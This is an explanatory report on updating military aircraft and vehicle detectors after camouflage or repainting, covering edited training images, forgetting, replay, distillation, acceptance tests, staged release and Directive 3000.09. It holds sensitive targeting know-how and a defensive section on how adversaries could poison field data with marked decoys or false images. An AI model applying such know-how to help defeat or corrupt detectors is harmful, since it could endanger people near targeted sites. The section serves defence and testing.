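Todd Humphreys, a specialist at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that developers would have to retrain a classifier with thousands of pictures of Russia's striped trucks, and that the painters could have changed the pattern by then. The UT Austin Radionavigation Lab repeats the estimate, but neither account supports it with a calculation or an experiment.

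The camouflage study suggests that Humphreys's figure of thousands of images is reasonable if it includes edited images. For three kinds of cover, Stein and colleagues used 1,080 edited images made from 360 photographs of plain vehicles. They needed no training photographs of camouflaged vehicles for the untuned edits. If Humphreys meant thousands of new photographs of striped trucks, that is far more than a team needs to get some improvement.

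Even after training on the best edits, the detector still scored about 18 points lower on camouflaged vehicles than on plain ones. No study here shows how many real photographs would close that gap, and it could take thousands. Part of the gap may be impossible to close, because a net can hide the features that distinguish two similar vehicles.

Generated images help most when real ones are scarce. Michaeli and Fried trained a classifier on a tenth of their aircraft training photographs, about three for each of 100 variants. Adding images generated with SaSPA raised its accuracy from 27% to 41%. With all the training photographs, about 33 per variant, accuracy was 84.3% without generated images and 85.4% with them. Adding the remaining real photographs therefore improved accuracy far more than adding generated images did.

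The number of images alone is also a poor predictor of success. Among the 14 military types in Van Etten's experiments, the number of real training examples explained only about a tenth of the differences in F1. The Su-27 did worse than its number of examples would suggest, mainly because of the confusion with the MiG-31 mentioned earlier.

Adding many generated images can be useless if they are the wrong kind. Liang, Tureci and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing*, trained a classifier on everyday objects that usually appeared in the same few settings. Adding 229,000 images generated from simple text descriptions lowered its accuracy on the hardest combination of object and setting from 35.0% to 33.5%. Adding the same number of images from a method that imitated each original photograph's appearance instead raised it to 49.2%.

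A team with only a few real photographs of a new scheme also has to decide how many to keep for testing. Suppose it has 30, uses 14 to tune an image editor and tests the updated detector on the other 16. If the detector finds the aircraft in 12 of those, its recall is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 90%. A few dozen photographs may therefore be enough to make useful training images but too few to show that the update worked.

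### Checking the edited images

Training images can tolerate more faults than matched pairs for testing. In the camouflage study, about 10% of the edits were faulty, but removing them made no consistent difference to the detector. Even so, one person spending ten seconds on each could check 1,080 edits in three hours, and some faults are more dangerous than others. These are the main things to check:

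- **The outline is the same.** The reviewer compares each edit with its original and rejects it if the wings, tail, engines or overall proportions have changed. If the editor worked from a line drawing, the reviewer also looks for traces of the old markings.
- **The label is still correct.** Someone who knows the aircraft should be able to name its type from the edited image, and the box should still fit. An automatic check with the old detector is risky, because it may reject the images that the new detector most needs. When Michaeli and Fried kept only images of car parts that their existing classifier named correctly, accuracy fell from 49.4% with no filter to 47.4%. Accepting an image if the correct label was among the classifier's ten best guesses gave 49.8%.
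- **The markings are plausible.** Stripes should have the right width, follow the surface and be in the same place on each aircraft. Added objects should rest on the airframe and cast shadows. Liang, Tureci and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong: an editor removed a skier from a photograph and left the skis floating in the air.
- **Nothing in the editing reveals the type.** If a team edits only F-16s, any trace of the software, such as unusually sharp edges, becomes evidence for "F-16". The team should edit the same share of every type. It can then hide the aircraft in each image and train a small classifier to guess the type from what remains. If the classifier does better on edited images than on the originals, the edits probably contain a clue.

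Editing traces can still cause problems when all types are edited in the same way. Stein and colleagues treated every class alike, but a detector trained only on Flux edits scored 28 on plain vehicles, compared with 87 for one trained on the original photographs. They concluded that the Flux-trained detector had learned features of the editing that real photographs lack. Keeping plenty of unedited photographs in the training set prevented this loss.

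If only F-16s carry the new markings in the training set, the model can learn to label anything with those markings an F-16. Marijan, interviewed for Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*, warned that a system trained too hard on one pattern could flag a logo on a civilian vehicle. The team should therefore put the same stripes on other aircraft types in the training set, each with its correct label, and include striped objects that are not aircraft, with no bounding box.

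## Retraining without losing the old appearances

Developers can train a detector on images of a repainted aircraft, but this may make it worse at recognising aircraft in their old paint. Researchers call this forgetting, and it can be severe even when the class labels stay the same. Developers usually guard against it by including old images, or the old detector's outputs, in the new training.

### Labelling the repainted aircraft

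A striped F-16 keeps the type label "F-16". The team records the paint scheme in a separate field so it can find and count the striped aircraft later. If users want the detector to report the scheme too, developers can add a second output for it.

Labelling striped F-16s as a new type causes several problems. They have the same airframe as grey F-16s, so a detector can separate the two classes only by their paint, and training strengthens the reliance on paint that caused the trouble. An F-16 that later appears in sand-coloured paint fits neither class. The detector also has to learn the new class's airframe from only a few striped images, because the thousands of grey F-16 images are labelled as a different type.

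A detector can also split its confidence between the two classes. In some detectors, including Faster R-CNN, the class scores for a box add up to 1. An F-16 with faded stripes might get 0.45 for "F-16" and 0.40 for "striped F-16". With a threshold of 0.5, the software drops the box, although the two scores add up to 0.85. A team that inherits such labels can add the scores before applying the threshold.

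*Incremental concept learning with few training examples and hierarchical classification* (Bouma, Eendebak and colleagues, 2015) found that a detector got worse when its hardest negative examples came from closely related classes, and solved this with a hierarchy of classes. Grey and striped F-16s are very closely related classes, so if a team needs both labels, the paint scheme should sit below the aircraft type in such a hierarchy.

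Some public datasets already define separate classes for temporary states of the same object. Tsourveloudis (2026), in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, notes that one collection of aerial images separates "working chimney" from "unworking chimney", so a detector has to detect smoke as well as a chimney.

The team also has to label every aircraft in the new images, not only the striped ones. Training treats unlabelled objects as background, so an unlabelled Tu-95 parked near a striped F-16 trains the detector to ignore Tu-95s. This problem is common when adding classes to a detector. In *STAR-IOD* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of detectors on aerial images, unlabelled objects of the old classes appeared in 23.5% of the new training images from one collection and 57.4% from another.

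### Full retraining and fine-tuning

Suppose the team has 5,000 old images and 60 new ones of striped F-16s. In full retraining, the team starts again from the same initial weights as before and trains on all 5,060 images. This is the safest method because the old paint schemes stay in the training data, but it requires all the old images and as much computing as the original training.

Fine-tuning continues training the current detector on the new images, and is much quicker because there are only 60 of them. However, each training step changes the weights to reduce the error on those images, and nothing stops the error from growing on images left out of the training.

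Retraining on new images can severely reduce a detector's performance on old ones. Nguyen, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection*, trained one detector on three collections of thermal drone images in turn. "Drone" was the only class throughout, so the correct label never changed, as with a repaint. Nearly all the drones in the third collection were small or tiny. Fine-tuning on it cut the detector's mAP on the first collection from 0.640 to 0.068 overall, and to zero for large drones.

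The detector had learned little in return, as its mAP on the third collection never rose above 0.083. Its score on the first collection kept falling even after its score on the third had peaked. Yet fine-tuning had hardly changed the weights. The cosine similarity between the weights before and after was 0.987, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. Developers therefore can't assume that a detector retains its old abilities because fine-tuning changed it only slightly.

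The worst loss was for large drones, which the third collection did not include. A set of 60 striped F-16s would similarly lack grey F-16s and perhaps every other aircraft type. Retraining on repainted aircraft may cause less forgetting than going from large drones to tiny ones, because the airframe stays the same.

Developers can also freeze part of the model, leaving its weights unchanged, and fine-tune the rest. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting*, Gandhi and Gandhi (2025) adapted a small YOLOv8 detector to six kinds of fruit. Training only its last layer, the detection head, gave an mAP of 67.5%, while training about half of the layers gave 77.3%. Earlier layers extract the colours and edges that a repaint alters, so a team may also need to train some of them for a new paint scheme.

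Gandhi and Gandhi also report no forgetting, but their result is weak evidence that fine-tuning is safe. The score on everyday photographs was 36.7% no matter how many layers they trained. They tested this with a merged model that combined the new fruit head with the original head, whereas an updated aircraft detector would normally use one head for old and new paint. It is also odd that the score stayed exactly the same if the original head was really receiving input from altered layers.

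### Replaying old images

Replay means mixing some of the old images into fine-tuning. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their last step with 300 images from the first collection, 75 for each of four sizes of drone. They used one old image for every four new ones. mAP on the first collection, originally 0.673, fell by 0.311 with replay, compared with 0.605 without it.

They had picked the most typical images of each size, but picking at random within each size worked at least as well, with a drop of 0.221. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference may be due to chance. The 300 images were only about 0.2% of the first collection's training frames, which suggests that even a small selection helps if it covers the right variety. For aircraft, that means every type and paint scheme, and a range of airfields and image resolutions.

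If a team can keep all 5,000 old images, its main problem is that they far outnumber the 60 new ones. If the software draws images at random from the whole set, only 1.2% of those drawn will show the striped F-16s. With 16 images in each training step, about five steps in six will include none of them. If the software draws old and new images equally often, it will overuse the new ones, repeating each about 83 times during one pass through the old images.

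| New images as a share of training | New images drawn per pass through the old set | Times each new image appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 60 | 1 |
| 10% | 556 | 9 |
| 25% | 1,667 | 28 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 83 |

After 20 passes at equal shares, the detector would have seen each new image nearly 1,700 times. It could memorise those images, including the cracks in the concrete, instead of learning how stripes look on an F-16. Its error on the 60 images would be close to zero, but it might still miss a striped F-16 at another base.

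Developers can instead give each new image more weight in the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Bouma and colleagues found that unequal numbers of examples biased a classifier's scores and that giving more weight to the rarer classes corrected this. But giving an image 83 times the weight affects the model about as much as showing it 83 times, so the model may still memorise the new images. Adding variety is a better remedy. After adding 1,000 edited images of striped F-16s, equal sampling would use each new image fewer than five times per pass. A share of 10% to 25% is a reasonable start, and the team can compare several shares on images it has kept out of training.

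A study presented at a NATO conference added the Su-25, a Russian ground-attack aircraft, to a detector using 115 training images. Because the Su-25 was a new type for the detector, the study doesn't show how many images a detector needs to recognise a known airframe in new paint.

### Distillation from the old detector

Distillation uses the old detector to limit what the new one forgets. Developers make two copies of the detector and freeze one, called the teacher. They train the other, the student, on the new images and penalise it when its output differs from the teacher's. Nguyen and colleagues used this combined loss:

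*L* = *L*<sub>det</sub> + *λ* × *L*<sub>kd</sub>

- *L*<sub>det</sub> is the ordinary detection loss. It measures the student's errors against human labels, including errors in the position of the box, in whether it holds an object and in the object's class.
- *L*<sub>kd</sub> is the distillation loss, here the average squared difference between the student's raw outputs and the teacher's.
- *λ* sets the balance between them. A higher value preserves more of the old behaviour, and a lower one leaves the student freer to change. Nguyen and colleagues set it to 1.

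For a repaint, this loss pulls the student towards the teacher's incorrect output for the new paint. Suppose the teacher gives a striped F-16 a confidence of 0.38, while the human label sets the target at 1. If both losses were simple squared errors, the combined loss would be lowest at a student confidence of (1 + 0.38*λ*) / (1 + *λ*). That is 0.69 when *λ* is 1 and only 0.50 when *λ* is 4, so a strong penalty would keep the striped aircraft close to the threshold. Developers should therefore apply the distillation loss to old images and leave it out for the repainted aircraft.

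In the second step of the drone test, the detector kept 95% of its mAP on the first collection, with similar results in three training runs. Distillation may explain this, but the researchers did not train a version without it for comparison, and the second collection resembled the first much more closely than the third did.

*Teach YOLO to Remember* (De Monte, Dalle Pezze and Susto, 2025) made the comparison with YOLOv8, trained on ten classes of everyday objects and then on ten more. YOLOv8 produces 8,400 candidate boxes for each image, most of them meaningless, and ordinary distillation trains the student to copy them all. The paper's version of distillation gives more weight to boxes that the teacher scores with high confidence. The table shows mAP after the second round.

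| Training on the ten new classes | Old classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.0 | 72.8 |
| Ordinary distillation | 50.7 | 63.8 |
| Ordinary distillation and replay | 72.5 | 66.9 |
| Weighted distillation | 72.7 | 73.4 |
| Weighted distillation and replay | 73.5 | 72.3 |

Training on all 20 classes together gave 78.5, which no method fully matched. Replay added little to weighted distillation here, but it helped more when classes arrived one at a time. When five classes were added this way to an initial 15, the final mAP was 43.5 without replay and 60.7 with it. Cutting the store of old images from 800 to 400 lowered the mAP with replay only to 60.4. In *Focus, Align, and Sustain* (2026), adding replay to a method that already used distillation reduced the drop in AP on old classes from 3.5 points to 1.1.

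Results on aerial images are similar. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues trained a Grounding DINO detector on ten classes, including "airplane", then on ten others. Fine-tuning reduced mAP on the old classes from 45.6% to 1.3%. Their method kept it at 40.7% by combining distillation with pseudo-labels, the old detector's labels for objects from the old classes in the new images. Detectors updated with two competing methods labelled some airplanes "windmill", one of the new classes.

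Pseudo-labels would save a team from labelling every grey aircraft by hand, but people still have to label the striped ones, because the old detector gets those wrong.

Both studies added classes, which probably causes more forgetting than retraining on repainted aircraft does. Their new training images had no labels for the old classes, so fine-tuning taught the detector to treat old objects as background. A striped F-16 has the same label as a grey one, so training on it at least reinforces the F-16 class.

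### A test with fixed labels and changing styles

The closest published test to a series of repaints kept the classes fixed and changed the style of the images. In *Orthogonal Knowledge Refreshing for Domain-Incremental Object Detection*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on photographs of six kinds of object, then on clip art, watercolours and comics of the same six. The table gives mAP over all four styles after the final round of training.

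| Method | Final mAP |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only the final prediction layers | 44.2 |
| Fine-tuning on each style in turn | 49.5 |
| Distillation, no old images | 53.2 |
| A replay method with 150 old images per style | 57.5 |
| Separate added weights for each style | 60.9 |
| The researchers' full method | 65.2 |
| Upper bound | 67.7 |

Fine-tuning caused considerable forgetting here too, even though the labels never changed. Afterwards, the detector also found a much smaller share of the objects in earlier styles, regardless of the label it gave them. Forgetting can therefore make a detector miss aircraft in old paint as well as mislabel them.

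The full method trains a separate low-rank adapter (LoRA) for each new style and stores no old images. For a 768 by 768 matrix of weights, a rank-16 adapter represents the change as the product of two smaller matrices, 768 by 16 and 16 by 768, so training adjusts 24,576 numbers instead of 589,824. After training, developers add the product to the original weights, so the detector runs no slower.

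The method also removes the part of each training step that is most likely to disturb earlier styles. Suppose a step would change two weights by (3, 4) and the old styles depend on the first weight. The method removes the 3 and applies (0, 4). It uses the model's internal features to estimate which directions of change to remove. This raised mAP from 60.9 to 64.9, and a further term that keeps each class's features consistent across styles accounts for the rest of the gain.

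A team that can't keep its old images, perhaps for security reasons, could use adapters in this way for successive paint schemes. The test shows that such updates can work under a large change, but not how much they would improve recognition of repainted aircraft. A comic differs from a photograph across the whole image, including the background, while a repaint alters only the aircraft. If the old images are available, full retraining or replay is simpler.

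### Adding reference examples

A system that names aircraft by comparing them with stored examples can learn a new paint scheme without retraining. Saeed and colleagues designed their aircraft recogniser to add new aircraft types this way. If F-16s were repainted with stripes, a user would store several images of the striped aircraft under the label "F-16". This takes minutes and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

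One example may not be enough, because in a vote among the five nearest examples, four Mirage 2000s could outvote a single striped F-16. Three or more striped F-16s among the five would win the vote.

The system should also store the examples separately instead of averaging them. Suppose grey F-16s lie at 0 on a one-dimensional scale, Mirages at 6 and striped F-16s at 10. The average F-16 is then at 5. A new striped F-16 at 10 is five units from that average but only four from the Mirages, so a system that compares averages would call it a Mirage. *ZODS-RS* (2026), which proposes a training-free detector for aerial images, describes single averages as sensitive to changes in the images and to the choice of examples. Its detector stores several smaller groups for each class instead.

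The method also depends on how well the embedding separates similar aircraft. *ProtoRAG* (2026) uses features from DINOv3, a general-purpose foundation model, to recognise closely related classes in aerial images. It found that visually similar classes overlapped in these features, so it trains an extra stage to separate them.

Adding references can also cause new errors. After striped F-16s are added, a striped Mirage may lie closer to them than to the grey Mirages, so the user should store striped examples of both. A reference index would be a useful stopgap for wrong labels while a team prepares a proper update, but it can only name aircraft that a detector has already boxed, so it can't recover any that the detector misses.

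### Prompting an open-vocabulary detector

An open-vocabulary detector takes a written description instead of a fixed list of classes, so a user could in principle type "F-16 with black and white stripes" and skip training.

Results on aerial images give little reason to rely on this. Tsourveloudis tested five such detectors on 3,592 aerial images containing 86,558 objects in 80 classes. The best, OWLv2, had an F1 score of 27.6%. It found about a quarter of the objects, and more than two-thirds of its detections were false. The other four detectors had F1 scores of 12.5% or less.

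Rewording the prompts did not improve Grounding DINO's F1, which was 5.9% when the model was prompted only for the classes present in each image. Adding "Aerial view of" to each prompt raised precision to 93% but lowered recall to 2.3% and F1 to 4.5%. Adding synonyms gave an F1 of 5.0%. The number of classes had a much larger effect, and prompting for all 80 at once reduced F1 to 0.5%. A long list of aircraft types and paint schemes could have a similar effect.

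Some of these models, such as YOLOE, also accept an example image as a prompt. That may suit a paint scheme better than words, but Tsourveloudis tested only text. All five models were trained mainly on ground-level photographs and had no further training on aerial images. Grounding DINO did far better in the study by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, who first trained it on aerial images. Open-vocabulary detectors therefore look more useful as a starting point for fine-tuning than as a substitute for it.

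### Adapting during use

In test-time adaptation, a model updates its weights on unlabelled images as they arrive. A teacher copy of the model produces pseudo-labels, and a student copy trains on them. Most methods then blend the student's weights into the teacher's, typically 0.1% at each step, so both gradually adjust to the new images.

The student can learn the teacher's mistakes and pass them back. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* that this problem can take a long time to appear. They tested classifiers on images damaged by noise, blur and similar faults. One adaptation method raised accuracy from 18.0% without adaptation to 27.3% on the usual test sequence, but when the researchers repeated the sequence 20 times, average accuracy was 7.9%.

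If each step blends 0.1% of new weights into the teacher, the original weights' share after *n* steps is 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>. This share falls to 37% after 1,000 steps and to less than 1% after 5,000, so the original model eventually contributes almost nothing to the teacher. When the researchers kept the teacher fixed, accuracy was 28.8% on the usual sequence and 31.3% on the long one.

*Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes a related failure in which the pseudo-labels become less varied until the model predicts only a few classes. Most of this research concerns classifiers, and *Generalization Under Scrutiny* calls test-time adaptation "barely explored" for detectors. One exception is *FogTTA* (2026), which adapts a detector to fog. Its confidence threshold for pseudo-labels leaves out real objects if set too high and admits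 false ones if set too low.

This method is poorly suited to new paint. In the earlier example, the detector gave 36 of the 200 striped F-16s the wrong type and missed 80. If its output were used as pseudo-labels, the 36 would teach it the wrong type, and the 80 missing boxes would teach it to treat those aircraft as background. More than half of the aircraft would therefore have wrong or missing labels that make the detector worse. A fixed teacher would stop the errors from building up, but it would keep supplying the same wrong labels. Adaptation makes more sense for fog or poor light, where the detector still gets most aircraft right.

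### Ignoring paint too well

Training a detector to rely less on paint can also cause false detections. Geert De Cubber gave RFE/RL the example of a model trained on military buses, which should not also detect school buses. The two can have nearly the same shape, so colour and markings may be the main difference. This is an expert's warning rather than a test result, and no public study appears to have measured how often such retraining causes a detector to flag civil vehicles or aircraft.

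The toy score for the Tu-95 shows how training with many colours could make the detector mistake an airliner for a bomber. Suppose the outline of a four-engined civil airliner contributes 1.6 to the "Tu-95" score, its white paint contributes −1.0, and an offset of 1.5 is subtracted. The total is −0.9, the confidence is 0.29, and the software draws no box. If the training reduces the contribution of paint to zero, the total rises to 0.1 and the confidence to 0.52. That is just above the threshold, so the software labels the airliner a Tu-95, although the same change would help it find a repainted Tu-95.

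The team can reduce this risk by adding correctly labelled images of similar civil aircraft, in many colours, to the training set. The detector then has to find differences in the airframe, such as the shape of the wings or nose. The most similar aircraft need care, given what Bouma and colleagues found about closely related negatives. A hierarchy may help again, with a broad class such as "large four-engined aircraft" above the individual types. If the image is too coarse to show the difference, the detector can report the broad class and leave the type to an analyst.

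These errors matter most where software selects targets. RFE/RL reports that Ukrainian drones have attacked trucks on roads that civilian vehicles also use. A Brave1 spokesperson told the broadcaster that a human always authorises a strike. That person has a chance to catch a false detection, but still needs to see the colours and markings that the detector has learned to ignore.

The airframe alone doesn't always show whether an aircraft is military or civil. The military C-40 and the civil Boeing 737 share one type label, so even a perfect type detector can't distinguish them. The user needs a separate operator label, based on markings, location or other records, and that label should be "unknown" when the evidence is unclear.

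## Approving an update and keeping pace with further changes

A retrained detector may recognise striped F-16s and still be worse than the old one, because it may no longer recognise aircraft in older schemes or may label every striped fighter "F-16". The team needs to run a fixed set of acceptance tests before users rely on an update, and to finish them quickly because the aircraft's owner may change the paint again.

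### Acceptance tests

The team sets a limit for each test before running it, so nobody can adjust it to suit the results. In this hypothetical example, each image shows one aircraft, and none of the images was used in training. "Correct" means the detector found the aircraft and named its type.

| Test | Images | Old detector | Updated detector | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped F-16s | 200 | 42% correct | 81% correct | At least 75% |
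| Aircraft in all earlier schemes | 5,000 | 90.0% correct | 90.4% correct | No type or scheme more than 3 points worse |
| Similar fighters, half of them striped | 400 | 3% labelled "F-16" | 9% labelled "F-16" | At most 4% |
| Civil jets | 100 | None labelled "F-16" | None labelled "F-16" | None |
| F-16s in a splinter pattern absent from training | 200 | 45% correct | 48% correct | None set |

The updated model passes on striped F-16s but fails on similar fighters. It labels 30 of the 200 striped fighters of other types "F-16", compared with 6 of the 200 plain ones, so it has partly learned that stripes mean "F-16". The team should add more striped fighters of other types to the training images and try again.

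Testing on the unseen splinter pattern shows whether the update taught the detector more than one pattern. Accuracy on striped F-16s nearly doubled, but accuracy on the splinter pattern rose by only three points, which could be chance. The detector has apparently learned these particular stripes and little else. A large gain on the splinter pattern would have suggested that it now relies more on the airframe. The small gain is no reason to reject an update, because users still need to find striped aircraft, but the team should expect to retrain after the next repaint. The team should also test a plain repaint, since one unseen pattern is little evidence and a pattern that resembled the stripes would make the detector seem more adaptable than it is.

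Retraining can shift all of a detector's confidence scores, so the old threshold of 0.5 may no longer give the same balance between missed aircraft and false reports. The team should choose a new threshold using separate images and keep it fixed for all five tests.

The tests become less reliable each time the team uses them. If an inadequate update has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of ten such updates passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. Developers should therefore do their trial and error on other images. Once results on the unseen pattern have influenced a training decision, the team needs a different unseen pattern for the next update.

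### New errors behind a better average

On the 5,000 images of earlier schemes, the updated detector looks slightly better overall than the old one, but comparing their results image by image shows many new errors.

| | Updated detector correct | Updated detector wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old detector correct** | 4,350 | 150 | 4,500 |
| **Old detector wrong** | 170 | 330 | 500 |
| **Total** | 4,520 | 480 | 5,000 |

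The update corrects 170 errors but introduces 150 new ones, which researchers call negative flips. The net gain of 20 images raises accuracy by 0.4 points, a figure that doesn't show the 150 new errors.

Errors introduced by an update can do more harm than old ones because users have learned to allow for the old ones. An analyst who knows that a detector often confuses the Su-27 with the MiG-31 will check those labels and trust the others. After the update, some of the trusted labels may be wrong, and the analyst will not know from experience which ones.

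The new errors may also fall mainly on one group. Suppose the test set includes 300 F-16s in an older green scheme that the replayed training images barely covered. If 80 of the 150 new errors involve these aircraft and the update corrects only five old errors on them, accuracy on green F-16s falls by 75 / 300, or 25 percentage points. This exceeds the three-point limit, so the update fails even though average accuracy has risen.

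Some new errors come from chance in training, not from the striped images. To measure this, developers can retrain on the old images alone from a different random start. If that detector introduces about 130 new errors, the striped images probably explain few of the 150. Averaging the outputs of several training runs usually reduces chance errors but takes more computing. To fix the errors on the green F-16s, developers can replay more images of that scheme during training.

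Errors also differ in their consequences. Confusing two military transports may waste a minute of an analyst's time, while labelling an airliner as a bomber could be far more serious. The team may decide to allow no errors of the more serious kind in its tests, but finding none doesn't prove that they never happen.

### No failures in 100 trials

The update labelled none of the 100 civil jets "F-16". If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.03. The test therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 3%. For *n* trials without a failure, this limit is roughly 3 / *n*, an approximation known as the rule of three.

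At an error rate of 3%, a user whose images show 10,000 civil jets a month would get 300 false reports of F-16s. To lower the upper limit on the error rate to 0.1%, the team would have to test about 3,000 civil jets without an error. One error in a test of 100 jets would raise the limit to about 4.7%.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent. If the jets come from ten airfields, with ten at each and a correlation of 0.1 between results at the same airfield, 100 jets give about as much information as 53 independent ones. The limit is then nearly 6%. The limit also applies only to the kinds of aircraft in the test, so testing 100 white jets gives no assurance about a striped one.

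### Releasing the update in stages

Test images never include everything that users will encounter, so the team should next run the old and new detectors on the same live images. At first, users see only the old detector's output while the team compares the two. If the detectors disagree about 6% of 2,000 aircraft a day, an analyst can settle the 120 disagreements in two hours, at one minute each.

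The analyst should also check a random sample of cases where the detectors agree, because both were wrong on 330 of the 5,000 test images. Searching some whole images will reveal aircraft that both missed. Rare schemes take longer to check. If users' images show eight striped F-16s a day, the team needs 25 days to collect 200 examples.

US Central Command used a similar approach for new targeting software, which helped staff share data and approve targets. In CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), a panel transcript from a Washington research institute, Schuyler Moore described running the tools alongside the traditional process during real operations until users judged them ready. Users can tell from experience whether such software saves them time, but they may never learn about the aircraft a detector missed, so a detector also needs to be tested against labelled images.

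The team can then give the update to analysts at a few airfields, and later to everyone. Before each stage, it should decide which results would make it return to the old detector, such as more than 20 false reports a day or any airliner labelled as a bomber. It has to keep the old weights with their threshold, calibration and image-processing software, and practise switching back. Recording the detector's version with every detection lets the team find all the reports that a faulty update affected.

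Returning to the old detector would also cause errors, because it misses or misnames 58% of the striped F-16s. If the update's faults affect only green F-16s, the team might instead run both detectors and show analysts where they disagree until developers repair the update. That may be impossible on a drone with room for only one model. Drones already in use would also keep the faulty version until their crews replaced it.

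### Contaminated field data

The aircraft's owner partly controls what images from the field show. For example, an air force could paint a white cross on plywood decoys and leave them where satellites will see them. Labellers would mark the decoys as "not an aircraft", and the detector might learn to treat the cross as evidence against an aircraft. The air force could then paint the same cross on real bombers. Checking the labels wouldn't catch this, because they would all be correct.

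An adversary could also post edited photographs online with false captions, or break into the system that stores the images and labels. A few false images can have a large effect when new examples are scarce. If six of the 60 new images in the replay example were false, and new images made up a quarter of the training, those six together would appear as often as 168 old ones.

Provenance records reduce this risk. For each image, the team records the sensor, time, place and everyone who handled the file. It also stores a cryptographic hash, a code that changes if anyone alters the file. Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*, notes that images for US intelligence analysis must already meet standards for provenance, consistency and reliability. Pierson is a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government. With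 good records, a team can exclude images of unknown origin or limit them to a small share of the training data. But a genuine satellite image with perfect records can still show a staged scene.

Checking the labels catches other problems. Two people can label each new image separately, without seeing the detector's suggestion, and a third can settle any disagreement. They should also compare the image with others of the same scene from different dates and sensors. This can help expose fakes, because a painted silhouette casts no shadow and a plywood decoy doesn't show the heat of a running engine.

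The team can test for a planted association by drawing a suspicious mark on images of known aircraft. If the detector's confidence drops sharply, and a different mark of the same size doesn't have this effect, the detector has probably learned an association with that mark. Developers can also find which source causes an error by retraining the detector several times, leaving out the images from a different source each time. The acceptance tests should use only images from trusted sources, because otherwise the same false images could corrupt both the detector and the test meant to expose the fault.

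### Six months against one day

Moore used tyres on aircraft wings as an example of a change that can defeat a detector, but the main complaint was that updates were too slow. Developers might update a model only twice a year, and users had no way to tell them that an enemy had started covering things in tarps. If a fix for the tyres takes six months, the enemy can defeat the detector again the day after it arrives by putting something else on the wings. Gregory Allen, who chaired the discussion, cited a colleague's view that models in Ukraine need to change every week because Russian tactics do.

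A simple model shows when this argument holds. Suppose that every appearance is new to the detector, that the detector fails on it until an update arrives, and that work on the update starts as soon as the appearance is seen. If the appearance changes every *T* days and an update takes *U* days, the detector is up to date (*T* − *U*) / *T* of the time, or never if *U* is larger than *T*.

| Time between changes | 180-day update | 14-day update | 2-day update |
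|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 51% | 96% | 99% |
| 30 days | 0% | 53% | 93% |
| 7 days | 0% | 0% | 71% |
| 1 day | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Moore's argument is strongest for tarps and tyres, which crews can move overnight. Repainting a whole squadron takes much longer, so a slower update may still be useful. The model also leaves out some benefits of updating, since an owner may reuse an old pattern and training on several patterns may help the detector recognise the next one. But if the appearance changes every day, even a two-day update always comes too late, and users need a detector that relies less on the aircraft's surface.

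Moore's solution was to let users label new images themselves and submit them to retrain the model, using tools that require little or no programming. Alex Miller, chief technology officer for the US Army's chief of staff, supported this kind of self-service because the Army has too few technical staff to help with every task.

Central Command planned to test the idea in October 2024. It had chosen five vendors from about 100 applicants to supply models to five groups of users, who would have no contact with the vendors during the trial. The users would grade the tools mainly on ease of use. Such a trial can show whether users can retrain a model without an engineer, but it is less suited to showing whether their labels make the model more accurate. Moore presented the idea as a hypothesis and said it might be wrong.

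Users are often the first to see a change, and they know which aircraft matter to them. But they may label only the aircraft they were looking for, which would train the detector to ignore the others in the image. A hurried user could also mistake a decoy for an aircraft, and each person who can add labels gives an adversary another account to break into.

Pierson also wants faster updates but puts more of the blame on data access and approvals. Classification rules routinely keep developers from the images they need for retraining, and moving data between security levels slows each round of work. Approval processes then "freeze models in time". Pierson gives no figures for these delays and argues for wider use of computer vision, so the paper is weak evidence of how much time better rules would save.

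Pierson proposes including retraining, updates and monitoring in a model's original authorisation, and building permanent systems for labelling, retraining and validation. Developers would still have to pass validation tests, but wouldn't need separate approval after every change. Those tests may vary with the model's use, since an analyst may need to know only that an object is a tank, while targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90, with checks across different sensors, conditions and times.

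The two proposals complement each other, since labelling by users speeds up the start of the process and standing tests speed up the end. A team might label 60 images on the first day, spend three days making edited images and training, and run the acceptance tests on the fifth. It could then run both detectors on live images for nine days and release the update two weeks after the new paint appeared. These times are estimates, realistic only if the team already has its old test images, limits and permissions in place and makes matched pairs for the new scheme during the first few days.

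How much validation an update needs before release depends on how the detector is used. If analysts check every detection, they could receive an update within days, clearly marked as provisional. An update to a detector that helps a weapon choose targets needs the full tests before release.

### What the rules require

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, is the main US rule for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The directive covers a detector that points out possible targets to the operator of an armed drone, but probably not one that only searches satellite images for analysts, because it excludes systems that are not weapons.

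After a weapon's initial operational testing, the directive requires "appropriate" testing of any further change to ensure that critical safety features have not become worse. It has no separate rule for retraining, but new weights are a change, so this requirement applies. The armed service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the system or its surroundings that require more tests, so an enemy's new paint could make a test necessary even if nobody has altered the detector. The directive leaves the number of images, the pass mark and the deadline to the testers.

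Testers must also confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's AI on new input data, and officials check this again before the weapon enters service. A six-month wait for each update would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

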